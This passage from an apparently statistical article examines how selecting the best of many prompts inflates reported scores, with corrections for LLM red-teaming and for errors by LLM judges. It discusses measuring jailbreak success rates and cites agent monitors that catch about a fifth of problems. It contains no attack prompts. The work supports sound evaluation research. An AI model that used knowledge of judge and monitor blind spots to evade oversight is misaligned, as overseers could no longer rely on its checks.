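- Subtract an upper bound on the bias for as many independent candidates as the pool contains.
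- Subtract the same kind of bound for the effective number.

The bound for the effective number had the lowest mean squared error or tied for the lowest. It also beat the bound for the full pool on bias and on how often its 90% intervals contained the true value. The bound for the full pool subtracted so much from the score that making no correction was better.

### Does correlation inflate the bias?

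*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* concludes that correlation among candidates makes the bias larger than it would be if they were independent, but the paper's comparison of methods suggests the opposite. A correction for 105 independent candidates was far too large, when it should have been too small if correlation increased the bias.

The reported effective number is also hard to reconcile with the reported bias. An accuracy measured on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points. If errors are normal, picking the best of four independent, equally good prompts would therefore overstate the winner's accuracy by at most 5.1 points on average, and a bias of 8.8 points would take about 16 prompts. Non-normal errors don't explain the difference either. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian,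 2026) proves that the highest of M independent, unbiased errors can average at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) times the square root of their summed variances, whatever their distributions. For four prompts with a standard error of 5 points, that limit is 6.1 points.

One possible explanation is the approximation √(2 ln n), which often replaces k_n in such calculations. It is reasonable for large n but much too high for small n. For 3.5 candidates, it gives 1.58 instead of about 0.94. With a standard error of 5 points, it would translate a bias of 8.8 points into fewer than five candidates. It would also make the correction for 3.5 candidates subtract 7.9 points, close to the observed bias. If the researchers used it both to estimate the number of candidates and to calculate the correction, the correction may work well because the two errors cancel.

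A narrower version of the claim is defensible, since a pool of prompts with similar replay rates does have a larger overstatement, as the earlier formula implies. But this requires the prompts to have separate errors, and near-duplicates tested on the same items also share much of their error. If half the error variance is common to the pool, the selection part can't exceed 17.7 points, even when all the prompts are equally good.

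Viakhirev and colleagues directly tested the effect of sharing test items among candidates. They ran one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight configurations, varying the randomness of its wording, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. Each search for the best configuration used 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The winning score exceeded the winner's true accuracy by 3.5 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and by 21.4 points when each answered its own eight.

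Most of that difference comes from the smaller tests, since eight questions give a much noisier score than 64. A fairer comparison uses 64 questions per configuration in both cases. Applied to the reported figures, the normal formula gives an average highest error of about 8.5 points for eight configurations with separate questions. With shared questions it was 5.2 points, so sharing removed about 40% of the error. Across nine pools of language-model configurations and simple classifiers, shared items gave the smaller bias in all 220 comparisons precise enough to judge.

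Correlation between candidates' errors can provably raise the theoretical maximum of the winner's curse. If no errors are negatively correlated, the maximum for M candidates is (M − 1)/M times the square root of the summed variances. For eight candidates, this is about a third higher than under independence. Only unusual error distributions reach this maximum, and in pools tested on shared items, the winner's curse was typically only 37% of it. In ordinary prompt searches, correlated errors seem to reduce the winner's curse.

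### Reusing the same items for twenty rounds

Many searches run in rounds and reuse the same test items throughout. Hu and Tang studied this by running their instruction-rewriting loops for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the loop keeps the best of four new versions if it beats the current instruction on the reused items. They then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 held-out items.

In their model, the four versions share error because all are compared with the same current instruction on the same items. If that instruction scored high by luck, all four gains look too small. In their data, 40% to 56% of the error variance was shared, close to the 50% row of the earlier table.

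The shared error averages zero on fresh items but not on reused ones. Suppose the current instruction is right 60% of the time but was accepted after a lucky score of 70%. A rewrite that is right 65% of the time, and scores 65%, will lose to it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. With 16 items, the measured gains of instructions accepted later in the search were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model predicts 9.7 for fresh items. This fits lock-in, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Lock-in would mean that overstatement builds up more slowly than the number of rounds suggests.

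The winner's curse still builds up when a prompt search reuses test items. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before their main study, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. The tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), classifying banking queries (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77. In the Banking77 loops with 16 items, the reported gain was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

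The gap was largest relative to real progress when the search started from an already good instruction. The next table includes GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer that also reuses its test items. All figures are gains in percentage points.

| Search | 16 items: reported | 16 items: real | 256 items: reported | 256 items: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
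| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Each average covers four or five runs, so the small real gains are uncertain, but the reported gains with 16 items are plainly wrong.

A search can find a good instruction even when its score is misleading. In the main study, larger test sets improved the final instruction on TREC by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one, but produced no detectable improvement on GSM8K. GEPA's real gains from a one-sentence starting instruction were about as large with 16 items as with 256, probably because testing each program on fewer items let it try about ten times as many programs.

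Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new version. One rule used a prior from a pilot study, and another chose the winner on half the items and required it to win again on the other half. Full runs with these rules ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below runs that kept whatever scored best, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Using a standard significance test lost 7.4 to 12.3 points of real improvement on TREC because it rejected too many good changes.

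### What 64 fresh items can show

Across 151 runs with 16 items, shrinking each accepted gain by the loop's own estimate removed most of the overstatement on average. In individual settings, errors in the corrected gains still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because within-pool shrinkage can't detect a shared error.

Hu and Tang removed the average bias in reported gains by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the search had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search's nominal number of evaluations. The typical error of a reported gain (the root-mean-square error) fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

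An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains. If two instructions give different results on a fifth of the items, the standard error of a measured gain on 64 items is about 5.6 points, and halving it takes 256 items. Hu and Tang say that detecting gains of a few points requires a few hundred items. The fresh items also have to stay out of the search, because a red-teamer who dislikes the fresh score and goes back to look for a better prompt has started to select on those items too.

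### Repeated splits

SIREN, first released in May 2026, uses one set of items both to choose prompts and to score them. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply it to a frozen shortlist of prompts after a search has finished, with a pool of items that the search hadn't used. They split the pool at random, weight each prompt based on its score on one half, and use those weights to average the prompts' scores on the other half. They repeat this over ten splits and average the results. They calculate confidence intervals separately, allowing for the items' effect on both the weights and the final scores.

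The result estimates the average accuracy of prompts drawn at random from the shortlist with those weights, which can be far from the winner's own accuracy. In the main experiments, a prompt that scored 40% got only about 11% more weight than one that scored 30%, so SIREN was close to a plain average of the shortlist. With the same weighting, it would give about 0.21 for the hundred prompts of the worked example, while the winner's average replay rate is 0.38. A sharper weighting would bring the target closer to the winner's accuracy, but the mathematical guarantees require the weights to change smoothly with the scores.

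Most of SIREN's apparent advantage comes from the choice of target. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, in 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget. The table shows the average size of the error in percentage points.

| Reporting method | Distance from SIREN's target | Distance from the method's own target |
|---|---|---|
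| Winner's score on all items | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Choose on one part, score on the other | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Average of ten such splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The winner's uncorrected score did as well as SIREN when judged against its own target. The conditions were easy, with only six or ten prompts on a shortlist and more than a thousand fresh items to score them on. A single split did worst because it had fewer items for selecting a prompt and fewer for scoring it.

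The uncorrected score fails when there are more candidates and fewer items. In a simulation with 50 equally good prompts and 500 items, it was 4.29 points too high, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time. If the prompts had been independent, with an accuracy of about 50%, the score would have been 5.0 points too high. Because the simulated items varied in difficulty, the prompts shared some error, which lowers the expected overstatement to about 4.4 points by the √(1 − φ) formula.

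### From task accuracy to attack prompts

These studies all measure accuracy on tasks with known answers, and none tested jailbreaks. The closest equivalent in red-teaming is an attack template that the red-teamer combines with many harmful requests. The requests serve as test items, so the same arithmetic of shared errors and reuse should apply. Resending the winning template with the same requests would average out the target's randomness but would not remove any luck in the choice of requests. Measuring how well the template works on other requests requires new requests and correct judgements of the responses.

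If the red-teamer is searching for a prompt that works on one particular request, a lucky sample of requests can't inflate the score. The shared error then comes mainly from the scorer, and testing on new requests would not remove it.

The effect sizes are less likely to carry over to red-teaming. Hu and Tang had the model always choose its most likely next word, so each instruction's result on an item was nearly fixed. A target that samples its words at random adds separate noise to each prompt. This raises the effective number of candidates, which they point out should make the winner's curse larger.

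Attack success rates are also often near zero, where the normal formula underestimates the bias. Viakhirev and colleagues mostly observed overestimates. On pools whose candidates were all more than 95% accurate, with eight items each, the formula predicted a bias of nearly 8 points, but the actual bias was just over 2 because a score can't exceed 100%. With eight equally good candidates and eight independent trials each, the best score is about 2 points too high if the true success rate is 98%, and about 8 points too high if it is 2%. The normal formula gives 7 points in both cases.

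Near-duplicates also affect ASR@N. In the earlier example, at least one of a hundred independent prompts, each with a 2% chance, broke a request 87% of the time. If the hundred are really ten prompts in ten wordings each, and the wordings always succeed or fail together, the figure is 18%. Extrapolating from the number of prompts would then make the attack look much stronger than it is, and testing only such a pool could make the target look safer than it would be against a more varied attacker.

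## Comparing the corrections on one red-team result

Suppose a red-teamer tries 100 prompts on one harmful request and sends each prompt to the target 20 times. The average prompt succeeds 20% of the time, and the best one succeeds 12 times out of 20, so its selection score is 60%. The prompts' true success rates follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution, which has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. The red-teamer wants to know the winner's replay rate.

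These numbers are invented but typical of such a search. The best of 100 prompts from this pool would average about 13 successes in 20.

### The auction discount and shrinkage

With 20 attempts, a prompt's score typically misses its true rate by 0.085. The common-value discount is k_N times this error, so the auction rule gives

0.60 − 2.51 × 0.085 ≈ 0.39.

Shrinkage combines the winner's results with the Beta(2, 8) distribution and gives

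(2 + 12)/(10 + 20) = 14/30 ≈ 0.47.

The auction rule subtracts too much because it treats all 100 prompts as equally good, which would make the winner's whole lead luck. That is hard to believe here, because if every prompt worked 20% of the time, only about 1% of such searches would produce a prompt with 12 or more successes. Even if the prompts were equally good, the right estimate would be their shared rate of 20%, so 39% is wrong either way.

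In the Beta(2, 8) pool, two thirds of the variance in scores comes from real differences between prompts. Shrinkage therefore removes a third of the winner's 40-point lead over the average prompt, or about 13 points. Over many such searches, the winning score would average 65% and the winner's replay rate would average 50%. The auction rule would give an average of 44%, which is 6 points too low.

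Shrinkage depends on the assumed pool, though. A Beta(1, 4) distribution, which has the same 20% mean but is more spread out, would give 52%. The narrower Beta(4, 16) would give 40%.

In an early version of their work on product tests at Meta, Mudd and colleagues used the first run of 167 repeated experiments to predict the second. Ordinary shrinkage lowered the average error by 12% compared with the raw estimates, and their version, which shrinks extreme results less, lowered it by 21%. The raw 90% intervals did about as well as the shrunken ones, which suggests that these experiments had not been very strongly selected. Shrinkage should help more when a red-teamer keeps only one prompt in a hundred.

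### Adding the judge's errors

Now suppose that the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 15% of failures. The 12 successes are then only the judge's verdicts, and Beta(2, 8) describes how often the judge passes each prompt's responses. The 47% from shrinkage is also a rate of passed responses, and the usual correction turns it into

(0.467 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) ≈ 0.42.

The red-teamer has to shrink the score before correcting for the judge. The same formula applied to the raw score gives (0.60 − 0.15)/0.75, which is 60% again. At a true rate of 60%, the judge misses successful attacks in 6% of all attempts and wrongly counts another 6% as successes, so its errors cancel. A red-teamer who stopped there might conclude that the judge's errors were harmless and that 60% was correct.

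This kind of cancellation also happens in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model caught 87.1% of the real matches and correctly rejected 96.8% of the other pairs. With those error rates, its misses and false matches cancel out when the match rate is about 20%. The raw rate for pairs of AI reviewers was close to that, so the correction changed it by less than a point. For pairs that included a human reviewer, the raw rates were only 5% to 8%, and the correction mattered more. The formula lowers a raw rate of 8% to 5.7%.

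The 42% also assumes that the judge's error rates hold for the selected prompt, but in this example they can't hold for every prompt in the pool. A judge that wrongly passed 15% of every prompt's failures would pass at least 15% of any prompt's responses, but Beta(2, 8) puts about 40% of prompts below that level. The false positive rate must therefore vary between prompts, as it would if weak prompts mostly produced plain refusals.

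If the false positive rate varies across prompts, the winner's is probably above average, because wrongly passed responses help a prompt win. The corrected figure would be 33% if the winner's rate were 25% instead of 15%, and 49% if it were 5%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such differences can reverse the ranking of two attacks. For example, with a judge that catches 90% of real successes, an attack that works 30% of the time gets a measured rate of about 31% if the judge wrongly passes 5% of its failures, while an attack that works 20% of the time gets 38% if the judge wrongly passes 25% of its failures.

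Gao therefore recommends measuring the judge's precision and true positive rate on human-labelled responses from the same data. In the example, correcting for precision alone would give 38% instead of 42%, because it leaves out the successes that the judge rejected.

The correction is weakest when the judge finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges that monitor AI agents handling customers' transactions, and estimated that they caught about a fifth of the types of problem. If a judge catches a fifth of real cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is five times the reported one. But a reported rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people check some of the cases themselves. A red-teamer with such a judge might discard a good prompt because the judge reported no successes.

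### Sending the winner again

The red-teamer could avoid most of these assumptions by sending the winner another 200 times and ignoring the original 20 attempts. With a success rate around 47%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53/200) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points before judge error. The shrinkage estimate, by comparison, has a 95% interval from about 29% to 64%, and that interval is only right if the assumed pool is. The replay costs 200 attempts, a tenth of what the search used, and needs no assumption about the other 99 prompts.

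The judge's errors widen the margin. Even if the red-teamer knows the error rates exactly, dividing by 0.75 in the correction raises the margin from 7 points to about 9. If the red-teamer estimates the rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses that people have labelled, the margin is about 11 points. More replays can't reduce that margin below about 6 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's error rates remains.

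Adding the original attempts back in would bias the estimate only slightly here. They overstate the winner's rate by about 13 points, but they would make up only 20 of 220 attempts, so the combined rate would be about 1.2 points too high. Replaying several prompts and reporting the best would be a more serious mistake. If the red-teamer replayed five equally good prompts 200 times each, the highest rate would be about 4 points too high on average. The red-teamer should therefore fix the prompt and the number of replays in advance.

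Another design needs no new attempts because it splits the ones the red-teamer already has. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this design, with cross-fitting, to measure how much irrelevant text in a prompt harms a model's answers. It uses half of the repeated trials to pick the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the harm on those questions.

For a single attack prompt, though, splitting the attempts leaves too few to choose the prompt well or measure it precisely. Choosing on 10 attempts instead of 20 would lower the winner's average replay rate from 50% to 46%, and measuring that rate on the other 10 would give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Choosing on each half in turn might also select two different prompts, and the average of their rates wouldn't be an estimate for either one. Splitting works better for a large group, such as the worst tenth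 of a thousand questions, because the errors average out.

### Intervals that allow for the selection

A red-teamer who can't replay the winning prompt and doesn't trust any assumed pool can still calculate an interval that allows for the selection. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey published one such method in 2024. As Berman and colleagues explain it, the method uses the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 55%, the red-teamer would report this prompt only if it scored higher. Its score therefore follows a bell curve with everything below 55% cut off, and the interval contains the true rates that would make a score of 60% unsurprising under that truncated curve.

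At a success rate near 50% or 60%, a score based on 20 attempts has a standard error of about 11 points, somewhat more than the pool average of 8.5. With the runner-up at 55%, the truncated curve has its median at 60% if the true rate is about 47%, so the corrected estimate is 47%. This matches the shrinkage estimate only by coincidence. If the runner-up had scored 50%, the truncated curve would have given an estimate of 56%.

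The interval becomes very wide when the top two prompts have similar success rates. With the runner-up at 55%, the interval's lower end falls below zero. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid method that first calculates a very cautious interval, valid whichever prompt had won, and then searches for plausible rates only within it.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, object that the hybrid assumes normal errors with a known or estimable covariance. The hybrid also reserves part of the permitted 5% error for the cautious first step, so it never quite matches the ordinary interval, even when the winner is far ahead. Their alternative, the zoom correction, needs only a limit on how likely large errors are. It suits pools full of near-duplicates because it allows the prompts' errors to depend on each other in any way.

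The simplest way to protect against selection is to make the intervals for all 100 prompts wide enough that they are all correct at once 95% of the time. This makes the winner's interval valid but very wide. The zoom correction narrows it by giving less protection to prompts that had little chance of winning. It tests each possible set of true rates by checking whether the observed scores are surprisingly far from them. For a prompt well below the top, it allows an error of up to half the distance to the top rate. Errors that large are rare, so these prompts use up little of the permitted 5%, and the method can allow smaller errors for prompts near the top.

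The next table applies these methods to the winner, with the runner-up at 55%. Every row except the last uses the normal approximation with a standard error of 11 points for each score. The last row uses the exact distribution.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| No allowance for selection | 38% to 82% |
| Conditional on beating the runner-up | 0% to 80% |
| Hybrid | 16% to 80% |
| Protecting all 100 prompts equally | 22% to 98% |
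| Zoom correction | 22% to 98% |
| Shrinkage with Beta(2, 8) | 29% to 64% |

The zoom correction gains nothing here. It stops counting a prompt towards the lower limit only when the prompt's score is more than four times the interval's half-width below the winner's. The half-width is at least 22 points, so a prompt would have to score more than 88 points below the winner's 60%, which is impossible. With 2,000 attempts per prompt, the standard error would be about 1 point, all but a handful of the prompts would stop counting, and the corrected interval would be close to the ordinary one.

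The shrinkage interval is much narrower because it uses information from the whole pool. The other methods are designed to contain the winner's true rate 95% of the time whatever the true rates are, which requires wide intervals when there are only 20 attempts per prompt. Even then, their coverage may not be exactly 95%. When Berman and colleagues simulated success-or-failure outcomes, the hybrid's intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time in small samples. Their own alternative, based on a technique called empirical likelihood, stayed close to 95%.

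### Estimating the overstatement by resampling

Another approach is to repeat the selection on resampled data and measure how much the winner's score tends to be inflated. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) do this for public leaderboards of language models in *SOTA or Luck?*. They draw a random sample of the test tasks, with repeats allowed, find the model that scores highest on it, and subtract that model's score on all the tasks from its score on the sample. They average this difference over thousands of draws and scale it down, because a smaller sample is noisier. They draw fewer tasks than the leaderboard has because the usual method of drawing equally many can fail when the top models are nearly tied.

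On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the two leading models both scored 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues checked their correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

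A red-teamer could use this method on attack templates that were all tested on the same requests. Each draw keeps all the results for a request together, so it preserves any luck that the templates share. The method is less promising when each prompt has 20 attempts. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, with 20 to 100 observations, subset size strongly affected the result, and small subsets led to corrections that were too large. Xu and colleagues found their results fairly robust to subset size, but they had far more data, and they agree that there is no generally valid rule for choosing it.

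### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Resampling and selection-adjusted intervals don't correct the judge's errors. To do that, people have to read and label some of the responses. This is slow, so statisticians have looked for ways to get more information from a small labelled sample.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* distinguishes two approaches. One estimates the judge's error rates and inverts them, as in the calculation that gave 42%. The other, called prediction-powered inference, treats the judge's verdict as a rough prediction of the human label and corrects only its average error:

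estimate = average verdict on all responses + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled ones.

Suppose the judge passes 94 of the winner's 200 new responses, or 47%. People read 50 of the 200, chosen at random, and find that the judge wrongly passed four and missed two. The average difference between the human and judge labels is −2/50, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 43%. Since the labelled responses come from the winner, the red-teamer doesn't need to assume that error rates measured elsewhere still hold.

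The gain in precision is modest, though. With the error rates in this example, 50 human labels alone would have a margin of about 14 points, and adding the judge's verdicts reduces it to 11. About 78 human labels without the judge would do the same. If people read all 200 responses, the margin would be 7 points and the judge's errors would no longer affect the estimate. For one prompt, that is probably the best use of their time. Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts is more useful when a red team has thousands of responses to many prompts, or when its judge agrees with people more often.

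*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023. A 2024 refinement adjusts how much weight the predictions get. The paper cites a growing number of applications to AI evaluation, including work by Boyeau and colleagues (2025) and Fisch and colleagues (2026). It notes that most of them choose which items to test without looking at earlier results. The paper drops this requirement for rankings of language models, where evaluators may use the comparisons so far to pick the next pair.

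A prompt search violates the requirement because it keeps returning to prompts that have scored well. The simple remedy is to finish the search, then rerun the winning prompt and label a random sample of the new responses. If people label only the most alarming responses, the average difference in that sample won't represent the rest.

### Different questions need different corrections

So far, we have been estimating the winner's replay rate. Even if 47% is a perfect estimate of that rate, it can be the wrong answer to other questions.

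Suppose again that the judge makes no mistakes. For a developer worried about the strongest of the 100 prompts, the relevant success rate is about 57% on average, compared with 50% for the prompt that wins the search. An attacker who can send the winning prompt five times has about a 94% chance of at least one success. If the question is whether the search broke the request, no correction is needed, because it did so about 400 times in 2,000 attempts.

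Berman and colleagues tested this systematically for experiments that compare two or more treatments. No method was best for all seven goals they considered, which included no bias on average, a small typical error and choosing the best treatment. In simulations based on data from a commercial testing platform, cross-fitting had the least bias for the winner's own value and shrinkage had the smallest squared error. The empirical likelihood intervals were the most reliable, and the uncorrected averages were best for choosing a treatment.

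A red-teamer who only wants the strongest prompt should therefore use all 20 attempts and ignore the corrections, which matter only for the number in the report. The uncorrected average was also the best estimate of a treatment's value when that treatment was far better than the other, because selection had hardly inflated it and any correction added noise.

### When separate data still mislead

Whether testing a winner on new data is safe depends on how the result is measured. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines research that uses past data to choose better decisions, such as prices or medical treatments. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision, so researchers often predict it with a model. In 53 of 55 such papers in the journal *Management Science*, researchers relied on a model to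 evaluate their own recommendations.

Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail even when one model chooses the decision and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it. In one of their examples, the outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment, then drops to zero just before the full dose. If the drop comes at 95% of the full dose, a straight line fits the data well, with a typical error of 13% of the best possible outcome. Because the line keeps rising, the model selects the full dose and predicts 97.5% of the best outcome, when the real outcome is zero. A second straight line, fitted to new data, gives the same prediction. Separate data remove random noise, but this error is systematic, and the search selects the dose where it is largest.

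They also simulated placing refugees in 43 American locations, using data in which no placement policy could improve employment. The standard methods still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Those methods reused the model that had chosen the placements or refitted it to resampled versions of the same data. The simulation therefore doesn't test evaluation on fully separate data, and the case against that approach rests on the theoretical examples.

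A language-model judge is also a model, since it predicts what a careful human reader would decide. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 15% of failed attacks as successes on ordinary responses, but 40% on responses to the winning prompt, because that prompt elicits long, confident answers with no harmful content. If the measured success rate is 47%, the true rate is then about 13%. Two hundred fresh replays scored by the same judge would still give a rate within about 7 points of 47%.

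In the field that Bastani and colleagues studied, the standard remedy is to correct the model's predictions with real outcomes. If researchers know how likely each past decision was, the corrected estimate is right on average, though less precise if the model is bad. Prediction-powered inference makes the same kind of correction, using human labels as the real outcomes.

### Which correction removes which error

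The language-model experiments involve different errors, so no single correction would fix them all. The third column of the table gives the correction for each experiment's main error, whether or not the researchers applied it.

| Case | Main error | What removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues: prompts selected after one success | One lucky response from the target | Sending the prompt again | Judge errors on the new responses |
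| Monteuuis and colleagues: ten verdicts in a row | A judge that contradicts itself | Averaging repeated verdicts | Mistakes the judge makes every time, and the luck of the original response |
| Chouldechova and colleagues: one classifier picks from 49 responses, another judges | Errors that both classifiers share | Human labels on the picked responses | The luck of the response, if readers take the result as a prompt's replay rate |
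| *A Coin Flip for Safety*: up to 10,000 attempts per request | False positives that accumulate | Human labels on several passed responses per request | Real successes that the judge rejected |
| Yano and colleagues: a reward model picks from thousands of answers | High scores for wrong answers | Checking the picks against known answers, which corrects the reported accuracy | The bad picks themselves, which need a smaller N or a better scorer |
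| *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*: about 105 prompts on shared test items | Luck with the test items | New test items, or a discount based on the effective number of candidates | Sampling error, and for the discount, any error that all the prompts share |
| Hu and Tang: 16 test items reused for up to 20 rounds | Luck that builds up over the rounds | 64 items that the search never used | A typical error of 5.7 points |
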